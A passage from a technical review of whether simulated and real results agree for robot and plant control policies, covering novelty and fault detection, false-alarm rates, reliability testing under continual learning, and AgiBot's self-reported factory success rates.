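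Lademann and colleagues give three reasons why the agent failed to exploit changing electricity prices: it had no forecasts, the reward weights may have given too little support to long-term savings, and the discount factor reduced the value of later savings. These probably explain why it did not save more, but they are a poor explanation for the reversal, because the same policy had the same weaknesses in simulation and still won the comparison there. They could explain the reversal only if they did unusual harm on the three real days, for instance because of a jump in demand that a forecast would have predicted.

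Unequal starting states may explain some of the difference. The engineers controlled the heat demand in both real runs but could not set the starting temperatures. If a 5 m³ tank started one run 10 K colder than the other, it would hold about 58 kWh less heat. That is 1.6% of what a steady 50 kW load uses in three days, but 0.05% of what it uses in 90 days. With these invented sizes, a cold start could account for almost half of the real cost difference, but not for the loss of an 18% lead.

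It would be fairly easy to run both controllers in the simulator over the same three days, starting from the measured temperatures. Any remaining gap would then come from the model or the measurements, not from the season or the starting temperatures. The data set *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains the simulated and real results, and the control software is also public.

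Nobody deliberately changed the plant during the trial, so it did not directly test the effects of wear or new components. It still weakens the case for simulation, because if a calibrated model wrongly predicts how the plant behaves now, its predictions for the same plant with a fouled heat exchanger deserve less trust. Lademann and colleagues add that such plants change continuously, as converters lose efficiency and operators add equipment, and that each change may require a new model, new training and a new search for training settings.

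One response is to do without the detailed model. In *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control*, Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026) describe a prolonged deployment of an agent that needed no such model to control district heating in several occupied buildings. They criticise the field's reliance on simulations and short trials.

### Do simulated rankings predict real ones?

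A simulator can be wrong about absolute performance and still be useful if it ranks two policies correctly. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation between simulated and real results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Pearson's r compares the success rates themselves, while a rank correlation compares only their order.

On ordinary tabletop tasks, simulated and real results can agree very closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physics engine with a learned model that generates the next camera image, and its scores for eight policies correlated with those on a real-robot leaderboard at r = 0.989. *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low. The simulation was accurate enough for choosing between those policies, but not for promising a customer a success rate.

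Simulated and real results agree less when the work requires precision. *X2Real* (2026) ran one policy on many tasks and found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success on general manipulation. Including three precision tasks lowered the correlation to 0.74. The policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts but in none of the simulated ones, so a policy that works can also fail in simulation.

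The opposite error is more dangerous in a factory. In *CoRMA*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained policies for three assembly tasks in simulation and tested them on a real arm, adding an error of about 3 mm to the target position. Their method uses recent forces to estimate whether a part is, for example, sliding or jammed. They compared it with FORGE, an established reinforcement learning method for assembly that lacks this estimate. The table gives success rates in per cent, each based on 80 simulated episodes or 20 to 27 real attempts.

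| Task | CoRMA, simulated | CoRMA, real | FORGE, simulated | FORGE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 60.0 | 50.0 | 98.8 | 12.5 |
| Meshing a gear | 92.5 | 65.0 | 100 | 25.0 |
| Threading a nut | 91.3 | 59.3 | 67.5 | 0 |

An engineer who chose by simulated success rate would have wrongly installed FORGE for both the peg and the gear. The comparison may be unfair to FORGE, because Wang and colleagues were testing their own method and had moved FORGE to an arm that its developers had not designed it for. It still shows that a simulated success rate of 99% can guarantee little once parts touch. Simulated training can work for insertion, as *InsertAnything* showed on real parts, but nobody could have known that from the simulated score alone.

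High agreement doesn't prove that the physics is right, either. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed three real scenes in a simulator and compared two policies on each of three tasks. The simulator results correctly identified the better policy in eight of nine comparisons. But a language model estimated each object's friction and mass, and the simulated gripper holds an object as soon as both fingers touch it, whatever the friction. Oil on a part could therefore never make it slip. This shortcut is reasonable for choosing between two policies on a clean cup, but it means the simulator can't show what happens when the supplier changes its washing process.

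*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) also shows that a simulator's correlation with real success can depend more on its colours than on its physics. For routing a rope and pushing a T-shaped block, the correlation was higher without physics alignment (r = 0.83 and 0.91) than without colour alignment (0.71 and 0.53). For packing a soft toy, it was lower without physics alignment. The policies act on camera images, so wrong colours can disrupt them more than moderately wrong forces. A developer who tunes a simulator for high correlation may therefore improve its images rather than its physics.

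A plant needs a simulator that predicts the drop in performance, J(π, ξ₀) − J(π, ξ), when a condition changes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to testing whether simulators can do this. It ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 attempts in the real world and 11,800 across three simulators. Each test changed the image (such as its lighting or blur), the wording of the instruction, the layout of the scene or the object to be handled.

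On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by new layouts. Only one simulator, REALM, reproduced the full order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes reduced performance far more than new objects did, and SIMPLER had no test with new objects. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from REALM raised REALM's correlation to 0.88. These numbers are coarse because each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of change, and with five policies, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9.

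A plant that based its training on the pattern in VLA-Arena would prepare for moved trays and neglect new parts. Even REALM's success leaves the main question open, because an unfamiliar object differs in shape, weight and appearance at once. No test changed friction or mass alone, or used a worn joint.

### Changes that the developers did not know about

Testing whether a list of changes is complete requires changes chosen by someone who didn't write the list. According to Holder and colleagues, who include organisers of the SAIL-ON programme, researchers had often designed both the agent and the novelties used to test it, so the novelties were never truly unexpected. SAIL-ON therefore put a firewall between ten teams that built agents and six that evaluated them. By the end of the programme, each agent had to cope with eight types of novelty in three domains and a military one.

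Each trial began with normal tasks. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a change that lasted for the remaining tasks. They counted a detection as correct only if the agent reported the change after it occurred and had raised no false alarm before then. To measure the agent's reaction, they divided its score after the change by an ordinary agent's score before the change. A value of 100% means that the two scores were equal.

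Goel and colleagues entered an agent that combines logical planning with learned components. Its task was to craft a pogo stick in Polycraft, a world based on Minecraft. The evaluation used 288 novelties, each in three trials of 50 tasks. The basic version, which had no learned components, correctly detected the change in 83% of trials, reached its goal in 64% of tasks after the change and had a reaction score of 74%. The table shows its uneven results in five of the ten categories.

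| Kind of change | Example | Correctly detected (%) | Goal reached afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A fence blocks access to the trees | 95.9 | 82.9 |
| Actions | A rival starts to trade | 61.1 | 94.4 |
| Relations | Traders appear in different places | 96.3 | 48.4 |
| Environment | Wind alters the agent's movement | 92.2 | 41.1 |
| Events | Trees rot and grow back | 77.3 | 48.8 |

The wind is the closest to a physical novelty, and its category had the lowest success rate. The agent almost always noticed that something had changed but usually couldn't work around it. The version with both learned components had the best detection (89%) and reached the fewest goals (62%), though each version ran only once.

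Despite the firewall, these results are limited evidence of how the agent handles concealed changes, because the developers knew 216 of the 288 novelties while they were building it and the overall figures pool known and concealed ones. A separate test of the agent's image-based detector does allow a comparison. The team had set the detector's alarm threshold so that 95% of alarms would be correct on novelties it knew. On novelties from an outside team, 85% were correct. The detector caught more of the new changes, but it also raised an alarm in 29.5% of normal tasks instead of 19.4%. Goel and colleagues suspect that the outside team's normal scenes looked different from those they had prepared for. If so, their list of ordinary conditions was also incomplete, which would be an easy mistake to make in a factory.

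SAIL-ON's version of Monopoly shows that it is hard to predict which changes matter. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an agent that won 76% of its games under normal rules. In one group of changes that the evaluators rated hard, it won 29%, while its best competitor won 43%. In another group, rated medium, it won 94%, so the change had apparently helped it. Holder and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody has found a clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent. Engineers who plan to simulate only the important changes must therefore first know which ones matter for their particular policy.

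Polycraft has no friction, and its agents receive a tidy symbolic description of the world, which no plant supplies. The Angry Birds tests are somewhat closer. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021), the changes affect properties such as mass, friction or elasticity while the object looks the same. But people picked those changes to make an interesting test, whereas a plant's changes come from wear, suppliers and accidents. The success rates from these games are therefore almost useless for estimating how often a factory policy would fail. The firewall, which keeps developers from knowing the changes in advance, is much easier to transfer. A maintenance team could alter a test rig without telling the policy's developers how, and it would know better than a game designer which alterations are realistic.

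### What stops robots in the field

Records of what stops robots are rare and contain little information about physical change. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run on 96 real robots that learned from one another's attempts. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, and the fleet lost 1.3% of total robot time to faults. Of 30 incidents, which affected 22 robots, 19 were computer or network faults, nine were hardware faults, and in two the robot was not ready.

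Some interruptions are unrelated to the dynamics. The policies in this fleet ran in the cloud, so a lost connection could stop a robot. A physics simulator would not normally include such a failure, and retraining the policy would not fix it. It helps if the robot stops safely and a system restarts it. The stoppages at Neuromeka's motor station also had ordinary causes, a solder jam and missing cables.

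These counts cover only events that interrupted a robot. If worn gripper pads make a robot drop one part in ten, the robot keeps running and the log records no fault. To learn about physical change, a plant would have to record the cause of each fault and the quality of the work between faults.

### A test that would settle the matter

Supporters of simulation and supporters of adaptation disagree about whether simulation covers the changes that a plant produces. A plant's operators could test this by recording their predictions before the policy starts work and comparing them with what happens over a year.

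1. The developers list every physical change they expect, with the range of values used in training and the simulator's predicted drop in return across that range. They date the list and lock it away.
2. Maintenance staff who have not seen the list measure the plant on a fixed schedule: part dimensions in each batch, friction at the joints, sensor offsets, motor torque. They also log every repair.
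3. The control system records success rate, cycle time, scrap and stoppages throughout.
4. After a year, an outside team matches each loss of output to a change and checks whether that change was on the list, within its range and about as harmful as predicted.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) already provides a format for the list. For each simulated grasp, its "failure dictionary" records the friction (0.05 to 1.2), the mass (0.05 to 2 kg), the offset of the centre of mass and the outcome, such as a drop or a collision. A plant would have to add its own tools, sensors and wear.

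Measurements need to be scheduled because staff otherwise investigate only when something fails. The log would then omit harmless changes and overstate the share of changes that cause failures. The ranges need to be locked because a developer could otherwise claim to have foreseen any friction value. They must also be the ranges on which the policy was trained.

The result should be weighted by harm:

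coverage = output lost to listed changes within their ranges / output lost to all physical changes

Suppose a plant logs 40 changes in a year, and 36 were on the list and within range. Those 36 caused the loss of 50 hours of production, and the other four caused the loss of 150. Coverage is then 90% by number of changes but 25% by lost production. This would support adaptation even though the engineers had foreseen most of the changes. If coverage by lost production were high but the predicted drops were wrong, as the ETA trial suggests they might be, the plant would need a more accurate simulator more than a longer list of changes.

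Low coverage would not prove that adaptation works, since an adapting policy might fail on the same four changes. The plant could check this by recreating those changes on a test rig and running a fixed and an adapting policy on each.

One year of records from one plant would not be enough to test the list. A gearbox that seizes once every three years on average has a 72% chance of not seizing in any given year. If a plant recorded twelve harmful changes and all twelve were on the list, up to 22% of harmful changes could still be unlisted, at 95% confidence. If 100 harmful changes from several similar plants were all on the list, that limit would fall to 3%.

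No plant appears to have published such a comparison. Public data from the ETA factory provide part of what is needed. They cover the conditions under which the plant ran, including heat demand, electricity use, prices and outdoor temperature, at one-minute intervals from August 2024 to December 2025. The comparison would also need a record of the plant's own condition, such as how much efficiency the boiler had lost by the end of that period.

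## Can a harmful change be detected in time?

Further training on a machine needs a signal to start, and a switching design has to hand over while its fallback can still keep the machine safe. Policies with memory need no alarm, but they cover only the kinds of change their designers trained them on. For everything else, an alarm is useful only if

detection delay + response time < time to damage

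### Change, harm and remaining time

A detector may have to determine whether anything has changed, whether the change matters for the task, and how long the plant has before something breaks. As in the CartPole experiment, a large surprise does not always mean harm. For example, a jump in the slide's response b from 1 to 2.2 makes the policy with a gain of 1 fail but speeds up the one with a gain of 0.5. The size of the surprise depends on the machine and the model of it, while the harm also depends on the policy.

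The time available to detect a harmful change depends on whether the change is sudden or gradual. With a gain of 1, the error grows from the next step if b jumps past its limit of 2. If b instead rises from 1.8 by 0.01 a day, maintenance staff have 20 days before it reaches that limit.

### What detectors measure

Most detectors start from the prediction residual, the difference between the measured value x and the value x̂ that a model predicted. Dividing by the normal spread makes residuals from different sensors comparable:

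z = (x − x̂ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residual under normal conditions.

A second source of evidence is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of M models trained separately on the same data:

d = (1/M) · Σ ‖x̂ₘ − x̄‖²

where x̂ₘ is the prediction of model m and x̄ the average prediction. Disagreement can be calculated before the robot moves, and it rises when the robot enters situations that were rare in training. But the models can all make the same mistake, like the networks that predicted the chillers' energy use, so after a motor weakens only the residual may reveal the fault.

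Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, wanted an alarm without a threshold that someone has to tune. Their world model, DreamerV2, keeps a summary h of the past and forms a compact description z of the present from h and the current camera image x. They blank out the history (written h₀) or the image to find out how much each contributes, and compare the results using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D. Conditions count as normal while

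D[ p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h) ] ≤ D[ p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀) ] − D[ p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x) ]

The left side is the surprise, or how far the new image moves the model from what it expected from history. The right side measures how much the image improves the description when the model has no history. In a familiar world, the model can predict the image well from history, so the left side stays small. After a change, these predictions become less accurate and the left side grows. An unfamiliar image may also be harder to interpret without history, which lowers the right side. If the right side becomes negative, the alarm goes off immediately, because the left side is a divergence and cannot be negative.

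Zollicoffer and colleagues call the bound a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee. Kullback-Leibler divergences do not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the bound can be violated even when nothing has changed. They also found that the policy's uncertainty about its next action was only weakly related to the surprise. Operators therefore can't assume that a policy will become less certain about its actions when the physics changes.

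### False alarms at 20 readings a second

A common rule raises an alarm when a single residual is more than three standard deviations from its mean. For independent, normally distributed residuals, this happens by chance in 0.27% of readings. At 20 readings a second, or 72,000 an hour, that is about 194 false alarms an hour.

Requiring several extreme readings in a row removes nearly all of them. It costs little time after a large change but a great deal after a small one. A cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954, handles small changes better by adding up evidence:

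S = max(0, S + z − κ), with an alarm when S > h

Here h is the alarm limit, not the world model's history. The allowance κ pulls S back towards zero while conditions are normal. If the residual rises by one standard deviation and κ is 0.5, S grows by 0.5 per reading on average and passes a limit of 12 after about 24 readings. The table uses these settings, with a second sum for downward shifts.

| Rule | False alarms per hour | Mean delay, shift of 1σ | Mean delay, shift of 5σ |
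|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3σ | 194 | 2.2 s | 0.05 s |
| Two in a row | 0.5 | 99 s | 0.10 s |
| Three in a row | 0.001 | 72 min | 0.16 s |
| Cumulative sum | 0.14 | 1.2 s | 0.16 s |

Real residuals can cause more false alarms than independent, normally distributed ones. A cable that tugs at the arm for half a second can produce ten large residuals in a row, and a rule that waits for three will not filter them out. Heavy tails also add false alarms. If the residuals had the same standard deviation but followed a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the single-reading rule would give about 1,000 false alarms an hour instead of 194.

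Slow wear can go undetected when the software keeps updating its baseline. Suppose a residual drifts by one standard deviation a week and the baseline is its mean over the past hour. The baseline then lags by about half an hour of drift, or 0.003 standard deviations, which is too little to trigger the alarm. A fixed baseline would expose the drift, but the alarm would also keep sounding after every intended change. Averaging over sensors can also hide changes. The averaged residual of Domberg and Schildbach's car barely moved when socks reduced the car's grip.

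### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration sets a threshold without assuming that residuals are normally distributed. Engineers record n successful runs, take the highest score in each, and sort these n values from lowest to highest. For a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the value at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest of the 99 values. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1%. With only seven runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is one in eight.

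*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a single threshold based on the maximum score as simple but conservative. The threshold must allow for the most erratic moment of a normal run, such as first contact, so it is loose during quiet movement. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) varies the threshold over the run, using the mean score and a band around it at each moment.

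The permitted false-alarm rate, α, applies to each run. *Foresight* (2026), which uses a world model to detect failures in long manipulation tasks, set α to 10% on its real robot. On a line with one job every thirty seconds, that would allow 12 false alarms an hour. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

The guarantee assumes that later runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, and drift breaks that assumption. Suppose the maximum scores are normally distributed, α is 1%, and harmless wear raises them all by one standard deviation. The false-alarm rate then rises to about 9%, which takes false alarms from roughly one an hour to eleven. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, list hardware wear and sensor drift among the causes of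 changing conditions and recommend refitting the threshold during long deployments. Refitting restores the false-alarm rate, but it also makes the detector treat the wear as normal. Staff should therefore keep the old thresholds and check how far each refit has moved them.

### Tests with heavier poles, longer legs and more friction

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in normal simulated worlds, then changed the physics and kept running the agents with their policies fixed. The detectors worked from images. The table gives the average number of steps between the change and the alarm for the stronger of two versions of each change. RIQN, an older method, uses an ensemble of five models to feed a cumulative sum for each observed feature. The image comparison measures the difference between the image the world model predicted and the one it reconstructed after receiving the real observation.

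| Change | World-model bound | Image comparison | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thigh on a two-legged walker | under 0.01 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| More friction under the walker | 5.9 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| More friction under a humanoid | 18.8 | 8.1 | 12.7 |
| Heavier pole on a cart | 49.2 | 43.7 | 5.8 |
| More joint damping in a four-legged robot | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

The longer thigh is visible in the first image, but a heavier pole looks the same as a normal one and can be detected only from its motion. For damping, the bound's scores barely separated changed from normal conditions. A randomly chosen changed step scored higher than a normal one 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so at least some of those late alarms may have been due to chance.

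RIQN's quick alarm for the heavier pole is less meaningful because its false-positive rate in the cart task reached 68%. Its scores separated heavy from normal poles better than the bound did (89% against 77% on the same measure), so the weakness was in how it turned scores into alarms. The bound and the image comparison had false-positive rates of at most 1% in these control tasks, though the image comparison needed a threshold tuned for each task. If these rates are per step, even 1% would mean 720 false alarms an hour at 20 steps a second.

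*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that takes more time to decide whether something has changed. The agent balances a pole on a cart that can move in two directions while balls fly around it. It tracks 64 quantities, 21 of them prediction errors. For each quantity, the developers fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extremes, to the 100 most extreme values from 3,000 normal trials. The agent combines the resulting probabilities within an episode, compares their distribution with the normal one, and accumulates the evidence over episodes. A separate team chose the changes and kept them secret.

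| Kind of change | Detected | Mean delay (episodes) | Pole balanced after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balls themselves, such as their number or size | 100% | 3.8 | 74% of the time |
| The balls' actions, such as attacking the cart | 100% | 8.6 | 47% |
| Relations between things | 3% | – | 87% |
| Interactions between things | 1% | – | 90% |

The agent raised no false alarms. It missed nearly all changes in relations and interactions, but those changes hardly affected balancing in this task. The delays are more worrying. In the hardest version of the attacks, the alarm came after four episodes on average, and the pole was balanced only 32% of the time. On an assembly line, several parts could be spoiled before anyone noticed.

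Replacing the Weibull distributions with normal ones and a three-standard-deviation cut-off sped up detection (to 2.7 and 4.9 episodes for the first two kinds of change). But 17% to 33% of trials, depending on the setting, now had a false alarm before the change. Boult and colleagues attribute the false alarms to data that are not normally distributed, some with much heavier tails.

### Failure detection for robot arms

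Recent research on robot arms has mostly focused on detecting failing attempts, which is closer to testing whether a change matters. Ward and colleagues trained a small world model on successful runs only. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the model's uncertainty was generally higher when they halved or removed the block's friction. They then tested the model on recordings of a real two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in data-centre cables. Using the model's uncertainty, they correctly classified 95% of failed runs and 88% of successful ones. In one failed run, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable.

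A warning before the drop is promising because it leaves time to tighten the grip. But the evaluation had only nine failed and seven successful runs, and its results were averaged over repeated choices of the calibration runs. At one run every thirty seconds, misjudging 12% of successful runs would mean about 14 false alarms an hour. Prediction error did slightly worse than uncertainty overall (88% against 92%), but with so few runs the order could easily change.

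Camera-based detectors tend to react to lighting and clutter, while detectors based only on the arm's motion cannot detect when it has picked up the wrong object. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) avoids both problems by tracking the positions and relative motion of the objects and the gripper. Its simpler method compares these paths with expert demonstrations. On two sets of tasks, this method's alarms correlated with actual failures at 0.68 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the best competing methods. A learned predictor did better only in the scene with a moving conveyor belt. Because the input consists of positions in the image, an oily part would probably look normal until it began to slip.

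Detection times reported in this field can be misleading. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports detection time as the time of the first alarm divided by the length of the task's longest run, averaged only over failures that the detector caught. According to the paper, a detector can achieve a low figure by raising very few alarms, or by raising one immediately in every run. A value of 0.3 also does not show whether the alarm came before the part broke.

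### Fault detection in process plants

Process engineers have decades of experience with such alarms, much of it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant published in 1993. In *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on this simulation. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three: fixed limits of three standard deviations on each sensor, a set of linear models that each predict one sensor from all the others, and an LSTM (a neural network with memory).

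| Fault | Fixed limits | Linear models | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water, inlet temperature | 87.1 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| Reactor cooling water valve | 87.1 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| Reaction kinetics | 82.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Condenser cooling water, inlet temperature | 41.0 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
| Temperature of one feed | 49.3 | 66.1 | 20.7 |

After the condenser fault, the plant's control loops probably compensate for the warmer water, so most readings soon return to normal, but the relation between cooling flow and temperatures stays altered. Predicting each sensor's reading from the others reveals this change. A learned policy that corrects for a weak motor can hide the fault in the same way, which is a reason to monitor the policy's control effort as well as whether it succeeds.

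Other faults go undetected. Ammar Khodja and colleagues report results for 17 of the 20 faults, leaving out numbers 3, 9 and 15. According to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), most studies omit these three because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. Omitting them raises the average results above what a plant could expect.

Detection results from simulators also transfer poorly to real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added the same kinds of artificial disturbance, including sensor drift and oscillation, to recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility. The disturbances imitated cyberattacks, not wear. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances in the simulator.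 Detection rates fell unevenly at the test facility, where neural detectors did worst. The ranking of the 11 detectors partly carried over, but their alarm rates did not. A plant can use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but it has to set and test their thresholds on its own data.

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about synthetic benchmarks using data from a pilot distillation plant. Companies rarely publish such data, but *NoBOOM* offers labelled recordings from a running process at the chemical company BASF and from several smaller plants.

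### Changes hidden until contact, and harmless surprises

Some physical changes do not affect any measurement until shortly before they cause harm. Suppose a plug moves at 20 mm a second into a socket that is too tight, the force rises by 50 newtons per millimetre, and the pins bend at 100 newtons. The pins bend 0.1 seconds after first contact, which allows only two readings at 20 readings a second. A rule that waits for three readings would respond too late, however well it performed in the table. Slowing the plug to 5 mm a second allows eight readings. Reading the force 500 times a second allows 50 readings even at 20 mm a second, but the single-reading rule would then give about 4,900 false alarms an hour.

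The robot can also test for hidden changes early, while a mistake would do little damage. It can lift a carton by a centimetre to weigh it before swinging it across the cell, or move each joint slowly at the start of a shift to measure friction. These tests take time from production.

At the other extreme, detectors can react strongly to harmless things. In one of Zollicoffer and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent always approached a door from the left during training. When it later saw the back of the door, the detector flagged the view as novel, although the door had not changed. Training from both sides raised detection accuracy from 49% to 91%. A robot that has only ever approached a fixture from one direction could set off a similar false alarm. Ammar Khodja and colleagues note that operators of research pilot plants also keep changing the settings on purpose, so a detector must distinguish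 a new experiment from a fault, usually without labelled examples of either.

Different alarms should have different consequences. A small, persistent residual can trigger a maintenance ticket, because early wear is harmless and there may be weeks to deal with it. Stopping the line should require evidence of harm, such as rising contact forces or an estimate of b close to the policy's limit.

### Measuring delay against time to damage

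None of these experiments measures whether the alarm leaves enough time on real equipment. They report accuracy, simulated steps, episodes or fractions of a run. To find out, engineers would need a test rig and expendable parts. They would first introduce a change at a recorded moment with the alarm disconnected, and measure the time until damage. They would then repeat the change with the detector and fallback connected, and record when the alarm sounds and when the machine reaches a safe state.

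Testers have to set the false-alarm rate beforehand at a level that staff will tolerate, perhaps one alarm per shift, and check it over weeks of ordinary production, including product changes and warm afternoons. They should report the share of changes for which the machine was safe before damage would occur, counting every missed change as late. An average delay is not enough because it can hide late responses. If damage takes 0.5 seconds and the machine is safe after 0.1 seconds in nine trials but after 2 seconds in the tenth, the average delay is only 0.29 seconds, even though the machine is damaged in one trial out of ten.

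Slow wear would take too long to reproduce this way. Engineers could instead install used gripper pads and gearboxes from several known stages of service life and find the earliest stage at which the alarm sounds. Service records would then show how many weeks such a part usually has left.

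## Can a policy keep learning on a production line and still be shown to be reliable?

Once an alarm has sounded and the machine is safe, the plant can retrain the policy. Suppose a robot has inserted 30,000 connectors without a failure. A supplier then delivers slightly tighter sockets, and the policy learns to handle them after a night of further training. The robot now runs on new weights that nobody has tested on an ordinary socket. Further training can overwrite old skills, so the 30,000 successes are now weaker evidence that the robot works.

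Even if the policy had not been updated, its old success rate would no longer have been reliable evidence. A success rate is measured for a policy π under particular physical conditions ξ. The update changed π, but the tighter sockets had already changed ξ, and the old record contains no insertions into them. A plant therefore has to keep collecting evidence whether or not its policy keeps learning. Updates make this harder because each one can change how the policy behaves in every situation.

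### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Suppose a plant wants to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in less than 0.1% of jobs. If the true failure rate is p and the jobs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The test has to be long enough that a policy with a failure rate of 0.1% would get through it at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

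At 20 seconds per job, about 3,000 failure-free trials take nearly 17 hours. A test that allows some failures needs more trials. The last column gives the chance that a policy with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes the test.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Time at 20 s each | Chance of passing at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 17 h | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 26 h | 31% |
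| 2 | about 6,290 | 35 h | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 58 h | 57% |

The failure-free test has a 78% chance of rejecting a policy that fails only half as often as the requirement allows. A test that gives that policy a 90% chance of passing has to permit some failures, and it takes roughly 25,000 trials, or almost six days of continuous testing. The plant also has to set the number of permitted failures beforehand. If it keeps adding trials after each failure until the policy passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

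In principle, every update restarts the count of jobs completed without a failure. A robot that works 11 hours a day at 20 seconds per job completes 1,980 jobs a day. If it updates every night, no version reaches 3,000 jobs, and a day without failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. A frozen policy passes 3,000 jobs on its second day and can be shown to have a failure rate below 0.01% after about 15 days without a failure.

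Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If training produced twenty versions in a row that each failed in exactly 0.1% of jobs, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the failure-free test. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally among the twenty tests keeps that chance within 5%, but each test then needs about 6,000 failure-free trials, or 33 hours.

All these figures assume that jobs are independent, but jobs in one shift share a batch of parts, a hall temperature and a set of gripper pads. Twenty robots could run 3,000 trials in 50 minutes, but those trials would mostly show how the policy performs under that hour's conditions. Testing robustness to physical change requires trials on machines at different stages of wear and with different batches of parts.

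### AgiBot's robots on a tablet line

The most prominent claims about learning in factories come from AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, and its customer Longcheer Technology, which designs and builds devices for other brands. AgiBot's chief scientist is Jianlan Luo, whose team developed the human-in-the-loop method HIL-SERL. In November 2025, the company announced that it had deployed real-world reinforcement learning on a Longcheer pilot line (AgiBot, 2025). It claimed that robots learned new skills on the factory floor within tens of minutes and then completed 100% of their tasks. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) attributed these claims to the company and added no measurements of its own.

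Two larger announcements followed in 2026. All the success rates in the table are the company's own.

| | November 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Pilot line, "near-production conditions" | Test stations on a tablet line | Tablet inspection, streamed live for six days |
| Claimed success | 100% | Over 99% or over 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Published count | None | 2,283 tasks in 8 hours | 64,828 tasks in over 64 hours |
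| Reinforcement learning | Trained new skills on the line | Named as one ingredient | Not mentioned |
| Physical changes named | Part position and tolerance | Position errors up to 1 cm, different tablet models | Shifting material positions |

In April, AgiBot's G2 robots picked up tablets, placed them in test fixtures and then sorted them. AgiBot (2026) reported a success rate of over 99% on its website, but the newswire version of the same announcement gave over 99.9%. At one operation every 20 seconds, the first figure means up to 1.8 failures an hour per robot, and the second means up to one failure in about five and a half hours.

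CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks completed without an error. This is short of 3,000 and compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.13%, but it is still far more informative than most results from research robots. For comparison, Neuromeka's two failures in 324 cable operations are compatible with a rate of up to 1.9%.

The June figures would pass the 0.1% test if an outside party confirmed them. A success rate of 99.99% over 64,828 tasks means about six failures, which puts the failure rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence. But AgiBot's statement of 29 June also gives a line output of 17,625 tablets, or almost four tasks per tablet. If each tablet needs four tasks and each task fails 0.01% of the time, about 0.04% of tablets would have at least one failed task, and a customer would care more about that rate than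 the rate per task.

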